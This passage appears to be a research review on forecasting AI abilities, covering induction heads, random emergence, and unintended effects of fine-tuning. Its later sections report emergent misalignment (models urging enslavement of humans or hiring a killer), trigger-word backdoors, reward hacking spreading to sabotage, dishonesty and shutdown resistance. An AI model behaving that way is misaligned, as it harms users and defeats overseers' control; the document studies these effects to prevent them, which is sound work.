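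At the new rate of 0.156 a year, a developer starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's next window, in under five months. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would take nearly three years. The better estimate depends on why the loss sped up, which is unclear from the data.

A scaling law alone would not predict such a break. With a fixed method, each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling did. For the loss to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased its computing power much faster than before, improved its methods, or both. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart plots loss by date, and wishes for one that plots it by training compute. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the faster fall came from better methods or larger training runs.

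gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made use of computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

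If gw is right, neither rate is a good guide, because the fast months made up for the slow years. The loss fell by 0.23 over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the newest model, or a little under 0.06 a year, which would put the next window about a year away. Anthropic's data give this reading some support. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with less catching up to do would show a smaller change. But catching up may not explain all of the change, since Anthropic's loss still seems to have fallen faster than before.

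Two general indices of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no break at the corresponding time. In an informal note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis to explain this. They suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, as when they reason at length before answering. On this account, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss stays the same, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they owe to lower loss and how much to this skill. Both indices let models use many output tokens.

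This explanation fits the two odd periods in the record quite well. From 2023 to 2025 abilities grew with little change in loss, and in 2026 the loss fell quickly without a matching change in the indices. The indices may instead miss some of what improved, since a collection of benchmarks may not register progress on open mathematical problems. Either way, someone who extrapolated ability from loss would have expected too little in the first period and, judging by the indices, too much in the second.

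Forecasters can also extend a trend in ability directly, without using loss. METR measures how long an expert would need for the tasks that AI agents complete half the time. According to KIberblick, METR's latest estimate is that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly an eightfold increase in eleven months. Such a trend includes the effects of post-training, so it avoids the problem with GPT-4o and o1. It can be used to predict how long the tasks will be, but not which new kinds of task a model will master.

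### Before or after?

KIberblick reports Pachocki's view that perplexity has reliably predicted new abilities for years. But OpenAI published the values in November 2026, after every ability in the first four rows of its history had appeared. When a quantity has fallen over time, one can always find a value at which something impressive happened. The models' release dates would line up with the same abilities equally well.

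Pachocki's account suggests that his colleagues learned what the model could do in mathematics by using it. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared "one after another" in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He may have expected something significant from a model that strong, but that is different from recording beforehand that models would start solving open problems at 0.76.

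Pachocki stated only one part of the record in advance, the window from 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks a rapid series of advances like the one in mathematics is conceivable in AI research as early as 2027, but he doesn't tie it to a value in the window. He also allows that the new abilities may be ones that nobody currently tests for. This is reasonable, and it gives developers a reason to test widely when a model reaches the window. But the forecast is very hard to refute, because almost any striking result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. Snell and colleagues made a much riskier forecast for LLaMA 2. They named a test and a range of model sizes, so a single training run could have refuted it.

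## Why abilities appear abruptly, and whether knowing the cause gives control

Snell and colleagues could forecast where a jump would begin without knowing why jumps happen. For a few simple abilities, researchers have found much of the reason by looking inside models as they train. These abilities appear when parts of the network learn which earlier words to use. Researchers who know this might hope to produce such an ability on demand, or at least to predict when it will appear.

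### Attention and the induction head

A transformer treats a text as a sequence of positions, one per token, and its attention heads move information between them. For each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of that position and every earlier one to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the corresponding values. The weights for a whole text are the head's attention pattern, and a pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few positions. The conversion is exponential, so adding 5 to one position's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by e^5, or about 148.

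Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. One of their test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Suppose the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once and has now reached "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the pair works like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head puts its weight on the position just before the current one. At "Dursley", it copies in the information that the word before was "Mrs".
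2. In a later layer, the second head (the induction head) has a query at the new "Mrs" that matches positions whose preceding word was "Mrs". Its weight therefore falls on "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more likely as the next word.

The same two heads can continue any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens. They can also make predictions worse. In the book, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs" and "Potter" follows the third, and the model's prediction after that third "Mrs" got worse as the heads formed.

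An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until the first head does its copying.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 units of loss to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. They then changed the architecture so that a key could include information from the previous position, which a head in an earlier layer normally supplies. After this change, even one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated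 almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, so other mechanisms may contribute.

### Why half a mechanism is worth so little

An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head supplies its input. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so it does little to build one part of a mechanism that lowers the loss only when complete. Krakauer and colleagues' example of the unfinished program is similar.

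*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) measured how much of an ability remains when one part of the mechanism behind it is removed. It tested seven abilities at three model sizes in Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved throughout training. A median of 17% of the ability remained, whereas 50% to 83% should have remained if the parts had contributed separately. Removing an unrelated attention head had no effect.

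That is good evidence that the finished abilities need all their parts, but weaker evidence about how training assembles those parts, because a part that is useful by itself can form early. Previous-token heads, for example, appear before induction heads, which makes forecasting possible.

### The same model with a different seed

If an ability depends on several parts coming together, chance may determine when or whether they do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some copies adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

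A smooth rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can look like a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0, and the chance of success at three model sizes is 20%, 45% and 70%. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 40.5% to 63%. But the most common score is 0 at the first two sizes and 90% at the third, and someone who trains one model per size will probably see a jump at some point.

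Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found two groups. This counts against the idea that harsh scoring causes all jumps. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, so there was also a real minimum size. But some runs succeeded well below the size at which success became typical.

Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10% they split into two groups, and above 20%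 all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10%. Increasing the share of exam questions therefore improved the odds of reaching it in much the same way as using a larger model.

More data did not guarantee success. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Even when all of them favoured the grammatical rule, models trained from some random seeds learned the word-order rule.

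Resetting two layers is only a rough substitute for training from scratch, and the effect of random seeds in small models may not carry over to today's largest ones. But the result weakens conclusions drawn from a single training run at each model size. Nobody has retrained GPT-3 with dozens of seeds, so we don't know how much of its jump in three-digit addition was due to chance.

### What changes at the moment of the jump

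*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when an ability appears. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks are simple, such as copying a string, continuing a numbered list, or working out that if Mary and John are together and John gives something away, Mary probably receives it.

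On the copying task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The answer was a single token, so compounding errors over a long answer cannot explain the jump. However, the saved copies were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been gradual within that gap.

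At the same time, some heads changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant words. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers gave the same text to the last copy saved before the ability appeared and the first one saved after it. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier copy with the pattern from the later one, without changing the earlier copy's parameters, and repeated this for each head. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, the earlier copy performed nearly as well as the later one.

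So the earlier copy of the model already had most of what it needed, but lacked the right attention patterns. However, the researchers had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same example they then tested. They also found that different examples of the copying task became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the influential heads for two such examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Copying therefore seems to depend on a partly shared mechanism that the model doesn't learn to apply to every example at once.

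Developers cannot use patching to create a new ability, because the patterns come from a later copy that already has it.

### Supplying the right attention pattern

In artificial tasks, researchers can write down the correct pattern before training. Baherwani and colleagues gave a small transformer 16 random bits and trained it to produce 16 more. Each output bit was 1 if an odd number of the bits at three input positions were 1, and 0 otherwise. The three positions differed between output bits but stayed the same throughout training, and the model had to discover them.

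This is hard because knowing two of the three positions doesn't help predict the output, since the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Difficulty roughly followed these numbers. Tasks that used about half the positions were the hardest, and with 32 input bits the models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

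The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. If all 16 positions start with equal scores, a bonus of 5 for three of them gives those three 97% of the weight. The model no longer has to search for the positions and only has to learn to tell whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. When eight positions were relevant, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

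The bonus also worked on a task in which the colour of each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models trained without it made no progress on rows of 512 cells in 10,000 steps, while those trained with it began to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) had earlier tested a similar intervention, biasing attention either towards or away from the correct positions, and found that biasing it away slowed learning.

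This amounts to specifying part of the mechanism by hand. It works because the researchers invented the task and so know which positions matter. In ordinary text, the relevant positions change from sentence to sentence. The word that helps predict what follows "Mrs" may be the one that came after the last "Mrs", while the word that helps interpret "she" may be a name several paragraphs back. A model also spreads this work over many heads, and nobody knows the correct positions for all of them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest copying attention patterns from a stronger model, which would help only with abilities that the stronger model has already learned.

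A developer can still make the right pattern easier to find without knowing what it is. Adding attention heads helped on both artificial tasks, probably because each head is another chance to find the pattern. Other changes were less dependable. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that learns fixed rules for mixing positions, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured rows. Training on artificial data before any web text made models continue repeated words sooner but did not consistently help them continue numbered lists. That last comparison used only four seeds.

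### Producing induction through the data

Researchers understand induction well enough to aim for it by changing the training data, much as Chan and colleagues did with in-context learning. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text and continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but it formed in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. Larger batches did not help below the threshold. A mix that had worked earlier also failed to produce induction within 4,400 steps when it was introduced after 3,600 steps on plain text alone. The exact threshold is specific to Dong's experiment, since ordinary Pythia training produces induction heads without added passages.

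Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe a more general method for choosing data. They measure how giving slightly more weight to each piece of training text would change certain quantities inside the network, such as how tightly training constrains each attention head's parameters. These measurements form a matrix χ, so a small change dh in the data produces an internal change dμ = χ dh. To find the data for a desired change, they invert the relation:

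dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. In a model with 3 million parameters, this method could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction mechanism.

Wang and Murfet also trained models to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by counting whether there are equally many of each kind. The string ")(" passes the second check but not the first. They changed how many models learned each procedure by giving particular training examples more or less weight. This is close to designing how a model solves a task, but they had to know both procedures beforehand.

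Researchers may not need to study the large model itself. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that artificial training text developed with a 14-million-parameter model made induction heads form faster in a 160-million-parameter one, and that this text worked better than text developed with the larger model.

However, producing induction heads does not guarantee the wider ability to learn tasks from examples. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short passages to the pretraining text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Each passage was a string of 20 random tokens, repeated once. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning tasks from examples. On 14 standard tests, the best 1-billion-parameter model with added passages averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone.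 On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising words or choosing an item from a list, the natural-text model did best.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, which hurt the models trained on natural text the most. The extra passages had apparently produced many heads that could copy but that the models did not depend on. In another version, the second half of each passage repeated the first half backwards, but the models barely developed heads for backward copying. Data designed to exercise a mechanism may therefore fail to produce it, or produce it without making the model more capable.

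### Forecasting induction from its precursor

Knowing the mechanism behind an ability can also help predict when it will appear. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size, context length and how often pairs of tokens repeat affect when induction heads form. But a rule based on those settings gives the same forecast for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast individual runs by watching for the previous-token head.

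Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came when the strongest previous-token head put at least 10% of its attention on the preceding token, a median of 975 steps before induction appeared. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the jump had already begun.

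Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Many other proposed warning signs have never been tested this way, so it is impossible to know how often they appear when no new ability follows.

The first version of the rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe settled on this version before training new models under changed conditions. The prediction was correct for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and for 9 of 10 runs with a new language, again with no false alarms.

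Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In this language, the next token depended partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. The rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could not form. Howe fixed the rule by also requiring early signs of improvement at copying. The revised rule raised no false alarms in those runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs where induction did appear.

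The fixed delay failed as well. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and induction. Over 80 runs, however, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the time to induction. Howe therefore forecast that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right for all five runs at a new learning rate.

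Dong found a similar ratio in public models, where induction appeared at about 1.24 times the training step at which its precursor appeared. Keeping this ratio fixed, Dong estimated when induction appeared in six more Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. This was a fairly easy test, because five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on the same text with duplicates removed. An OLMo model, from a different developer, had almost exactly the same ratio.

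These results seem compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that timing is random, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. Nobody can tell before training when a model with a particular seed will acquire induction, but the remaining wait is fairly predictable once induction's precursor has formed. This gives developers some warning, though only after most of the wait is over.

### A stable order of skills

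Predicting which skills appear first would be useful even without predicting exactly when. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, performed on 91 small tasks during pretraining. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb, and 38 combined simple ones, such as giving that form in capitals.

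The models acquired abilities in much the same order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings, then changes of word form and factual knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 even between one model trained largely on code and another on ordinary language.

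Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because the tasks range from very easy to hard, and almost any learner would learn to copy a word before it learned multi-step arithmetic. The result also depends on what counts as learning a task. The orders agreed when it meant reaching a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but much less when it meant reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score. Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed standard is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score and still be bad at the task.

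They expected combined tasks to appear no earlier than their components, and 54 of 76 did. Another 19 appeared before one of their components and 3 before both. Knowing the components is therefore a useful guide, but a combined task may still appear first.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how accuracy on a combined task had changed during training, without testing the saved copies on it. They compared the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks whose progress they knew. On average, the estimates accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in accuracy over time. But they measured the activity on questions the model had answered correctly, so the method reconstructs the history of a skill the model already has, and would need changes to forecast a skill that no model has.

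### When nobody knows the mechanism

Induction is an unusually favourable case because its mechanism is simple, researchers have studied it for years, and anyone can test for it with random tokens. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Howe's method also needs many training runs, including some where the ability cannot form, whereas a developer usually trains its largest model once. Baherwani and colleagues say their results may not carry over to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

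Developers have some control even without knowing the mechanism. They can use a larger model, more attention heads or more of the relevant training data, all of which raised the odds of success in these experiments. That is often enough to target an ability they want, but it is less useful for preventing an unwanted one, because lowering the odds in a single run does not ensure that the ability will not appear. Wang and Murfet could prevent induction because they knew what to measure inside the network.

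Even a known mechanism may not be specific enough to serve as a warning. A developer who wanted advance warning of a skill like Claude Mythos Preview's exploit-writing would first have to find the parts it depends on. Many of those may be ordinary programming skills that any good coding model would develop. An alarm based on them could fail as Howe's first rule did, by going off whenever the parts are useful for something else.

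## Unplanned side effects of training for a chosen behaviour

Even when developers know which behaviour they want and have data that will produce it, training may produce other behaviours too, because it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. In the best-studied example, the training data was a set of flawed computer programs.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that never mentioned security. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

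The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a killer.

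Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley noticed the effect first, and the team published it in February 2025 under the name emergent misalignment. (A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users want.) They had expected the model to learn only the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict the result.

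To find the cause, the researchers trained three comparison models:

- one on similar requests answered with secure code
- one on examples of complying with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreak fine-tuning
- one on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security

None of the comparison models became misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the request differed, not the code. It rules out insecure code being harmful training material in itself. The second suggests that the insecure-code model had not simply lost its safety training. The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests but otherwise behaved well, while the insecure-code model still usually refused such requests but volunteered harmful advice to people who had not asked for it.

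Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by training on lists of numbers, instead of code, written by a model told to be evil. Other teams produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless advice about extreme sports. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. It also appeared in base models, so it does not depend on earlier post-training.

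A developer could easily miss the problem. The models gave harmful answers more often when a question was formatted like the training data. Some models that had seemed harmless gave such answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request. Stopping the training early would not have helped much. In an open Qwen model, the harmful tendency became distinguishable from that of the secure-code model after about 40 training steps, while the model was still improving at its training task.

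### A change of character

The model could have learned to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn this kind of narrow misalignment, but that general misalignment is measurably more stable and efficient. This helps explain why training produces general misalignment, but not why that misalignment includes statements about enslaving people.

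The leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to represent many kinds of people, because predicting novels, speeches and forum arguments requires predicting what each person would say next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly deal with that character. They trace versions of this idea back to 2022. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips flaws into other people's programs is probably not a competent and ethical helper, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like someone who would do other harmful things.

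A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence could build up. Suppose the odds that the Assistant means well start at 99 to 1, and that a malicious programmer inserts a flaw 50 times as often as a well-meaning one. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the user has asked for a flaw, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the answer is no evidence of malice, which matches the third comparison. Training does not literally perform this calculation, and real shifts are much slower, but they go in the same direction.

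Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues describe, used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which in ordinary text responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, was more active in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. This is good evidence because the researchers tested the feature's effect on behaviour directly, and because the feature already had a recognisable meaning in pretraining text. Another team found similar directions in a model's internal activity for traits such as sycophancy.

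Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is.

A more serious weakness for design is that the account leaves open which character a model will adopt. Careless programmers also write insecure code, probably far more often than malicious ones, so a model trained on it might just as reasonably have become clumsy and well-meaning. The account explains equally well why models trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. But the general idea had been in print for about three years when the insecure-code result appeared, and the surveyed experts still did not expect that result.

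### Learning to cheat, and a change to the prompt

Cheating is a more common hazard than training on code with hidden security flaws, which few companies would do deliberately. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests, the model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, and the reward then makes it do so more often.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. A reader's summary of Anthropic's account, persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, mentions desires for world domination and impulses to sabotage, neither of which the training had rewarded.

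The remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to reword the training prompt so that cheating counted as acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but the misconduct spreads less to other situations, because cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

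The method grew out of a control in the insecure-code experiment, in which the user asked for the flaws. The control was meant to help explain the effect, but within a year researchers had turned the same change into a technique for preventing the effect. They also influenced the outcome by changing the training data. According to Betley and colleagues, one team found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause broad misalignment, and that a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it, even when those examples came from a different subject. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which increasing the share of pretraining text describing AI systems that behave well or badly shifted the finished assistants' behaviour in the same direction.

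These methods still need testing in each case. In a separate 2025 study of inoculation prompting, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found that the prompts that best bring out a behaviour before training also tend to be best at limiting it afterwards. Developers can use this to choose a prompt, but the correlation was noisy, so picking a good one in advance may be difficult. In some cases, the protection weakened when the model trained on the same data more times. Developers also have to know what the model is learning to do wrong before they can write a prompt that permits it.

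Developers can miss such side effects even when they know about the risk. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, more than a year after the insecure-code result, even though it had some of the leading specialists on the subject. It left the data out of the next model, Opus 4.8. The data had also covered robustness against adversarial agents, so removing it may have made Opus 4.8 less robust.

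### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

When training produces something unwanted, the obvious response is to remove the data that caused it. This worked well enough for Opus 4.8's honesty, but it worked less well when the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove an ability this way in October 2026.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as it scaled up this training. It traced the ability to security-related text in the general data used for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which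 it could not recall once people had downloaded them, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score for the older Kimi K3. The last column gives an estimated success rate for a single attempt, on the simplifying assumptions that all three models had three attempts, that the attempts were independent and that the tasks were equally hard.

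| Model | Tasks solved | Estimated success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 54% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |

The additional training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material reversed fewer than 10 of those points. The published scores probably understate the effect of the cuts, because a model that gets three tries can become noticeably less reliable and still solve most tasks. By the estimate in the last column, the cuts reversed a little over a quarter of the gain. By either measure, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor, even though Moonshot tried to keep hacking out of the additional training.

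The most likely reason is that most of the ability depends on general programming skill, which the remaining coding tasks still taught. Anthropic gave much the same explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, but Moonshot's experiment is better evidence because Anthropic published no comparison with a model trained differently. Moonshot probably could not have removed much more of the ability without also removing some of the programming skill that people use the model for.

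Another possible reason is that the filters missed relevant material. Kimi K3 also knew something about security before the new training began, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer removed such material from pretraining too. The test is Moonshot's own, and chance could account for part of the difference because each score comes from one trained model. Maier's statement that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is too generous for the version without the cuts, whose reinforcement learning included security tasks.

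Moonshot says it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts put K3.1 Pro below that model instead of above it.

A few thousand examples can change a model's conduct widely, while removing a whole category of training data barely reduces an ability. The persona account offers a reason for this difference. A tendency to do harm may require only a shift towards a character the model can already represent, and a small amount of data can cause or reverse that shift. An ability requires working mechanisms in the model, which many different kinds of training can produce.

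### Predicting side effects from the data

In all these cases, people learned about the side effect by testing a trained model. Predicting it from the data before training would be much more useful. Ye and colleagues tried to measure how well people and models can make such predictions. Only a few dozen suitable datasets existed, so they built a system to produce more.

Their system searched for sets of about 150 questions and answers that look like ordinary training material but cause one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or acting distressed. In one of its methods, a form of artificial evolution, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets. The system generated each dataset, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on it, and used the best-scoring descriptions as the starting point for new variations. After checking the results with different,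 stronger judges, the researchers kept 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

They then showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so a random guess was right half the time.

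| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused (chance: 50%) | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for (chance: 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The 57% is a better measure of the model's skill than the 86%, and it is well above chance. When the model did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers.

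A developer would find the task harder in one way, because nobody would supply a list of eight behaviours. When the researchers instead had a model propose four side effects of its own for each dataset, none of the four matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets. The task would be easier in another way, because the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to spot, and ordinary training data has not been selected like this. Some datasets also failed to produce their side effect again on retraining, so even someone who read the data perfectly could not always be right.

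Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, look inside the model instead of asking anyone to read the data. They run the training examples through the untrained model (that is, the model before fine-tuning), record its internal activity at the last token of each example, and average the results into one list of numbers per layer, h. They then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activity a:

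new activity = a + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the average captures what the examples have in common, the model should answer somewhat as it would after training on them. This takes roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning the model.

The test used data that shifts a model's preferences without mentioning them. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each item as its favourite.

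| Item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the predictions are close. The third is in the right direction but predicts a mild preference when the actual one was near-total, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. The method does find something that a keyword search of the data and a reading by GPT-4o both missed.

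However, each prediction is the best result from a range of values of α, the strength of the push. In the Reagan tests, an α of 2 raised the preference to around 20%, while an α of 3 often reduced it almost to nothing because the model began to produce nonsense. A developer who has not yet trained the model has no result to compare the predictions with, and so can't use this method to choose the right strength. Wang and colleagues also used data in which every example had the hidden bias, and they expect mixed data to be harder.

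A developer can also fine-tune a small model on the data first and check it for side effects. This is still trial and error, but it takes much less compute than training the large model. Ye and colleagues found that 72% of their datasets had the same side effect in all five other models they tried, and that 82% had it in a model eight times larger than the original. Among the most surprising datasets, only 53% had the same effect in all five. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and common in stronger ones, so a small model could pass every test after training on data that would make a larger one dangerous.

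## The comparison with evolution and selective breeding

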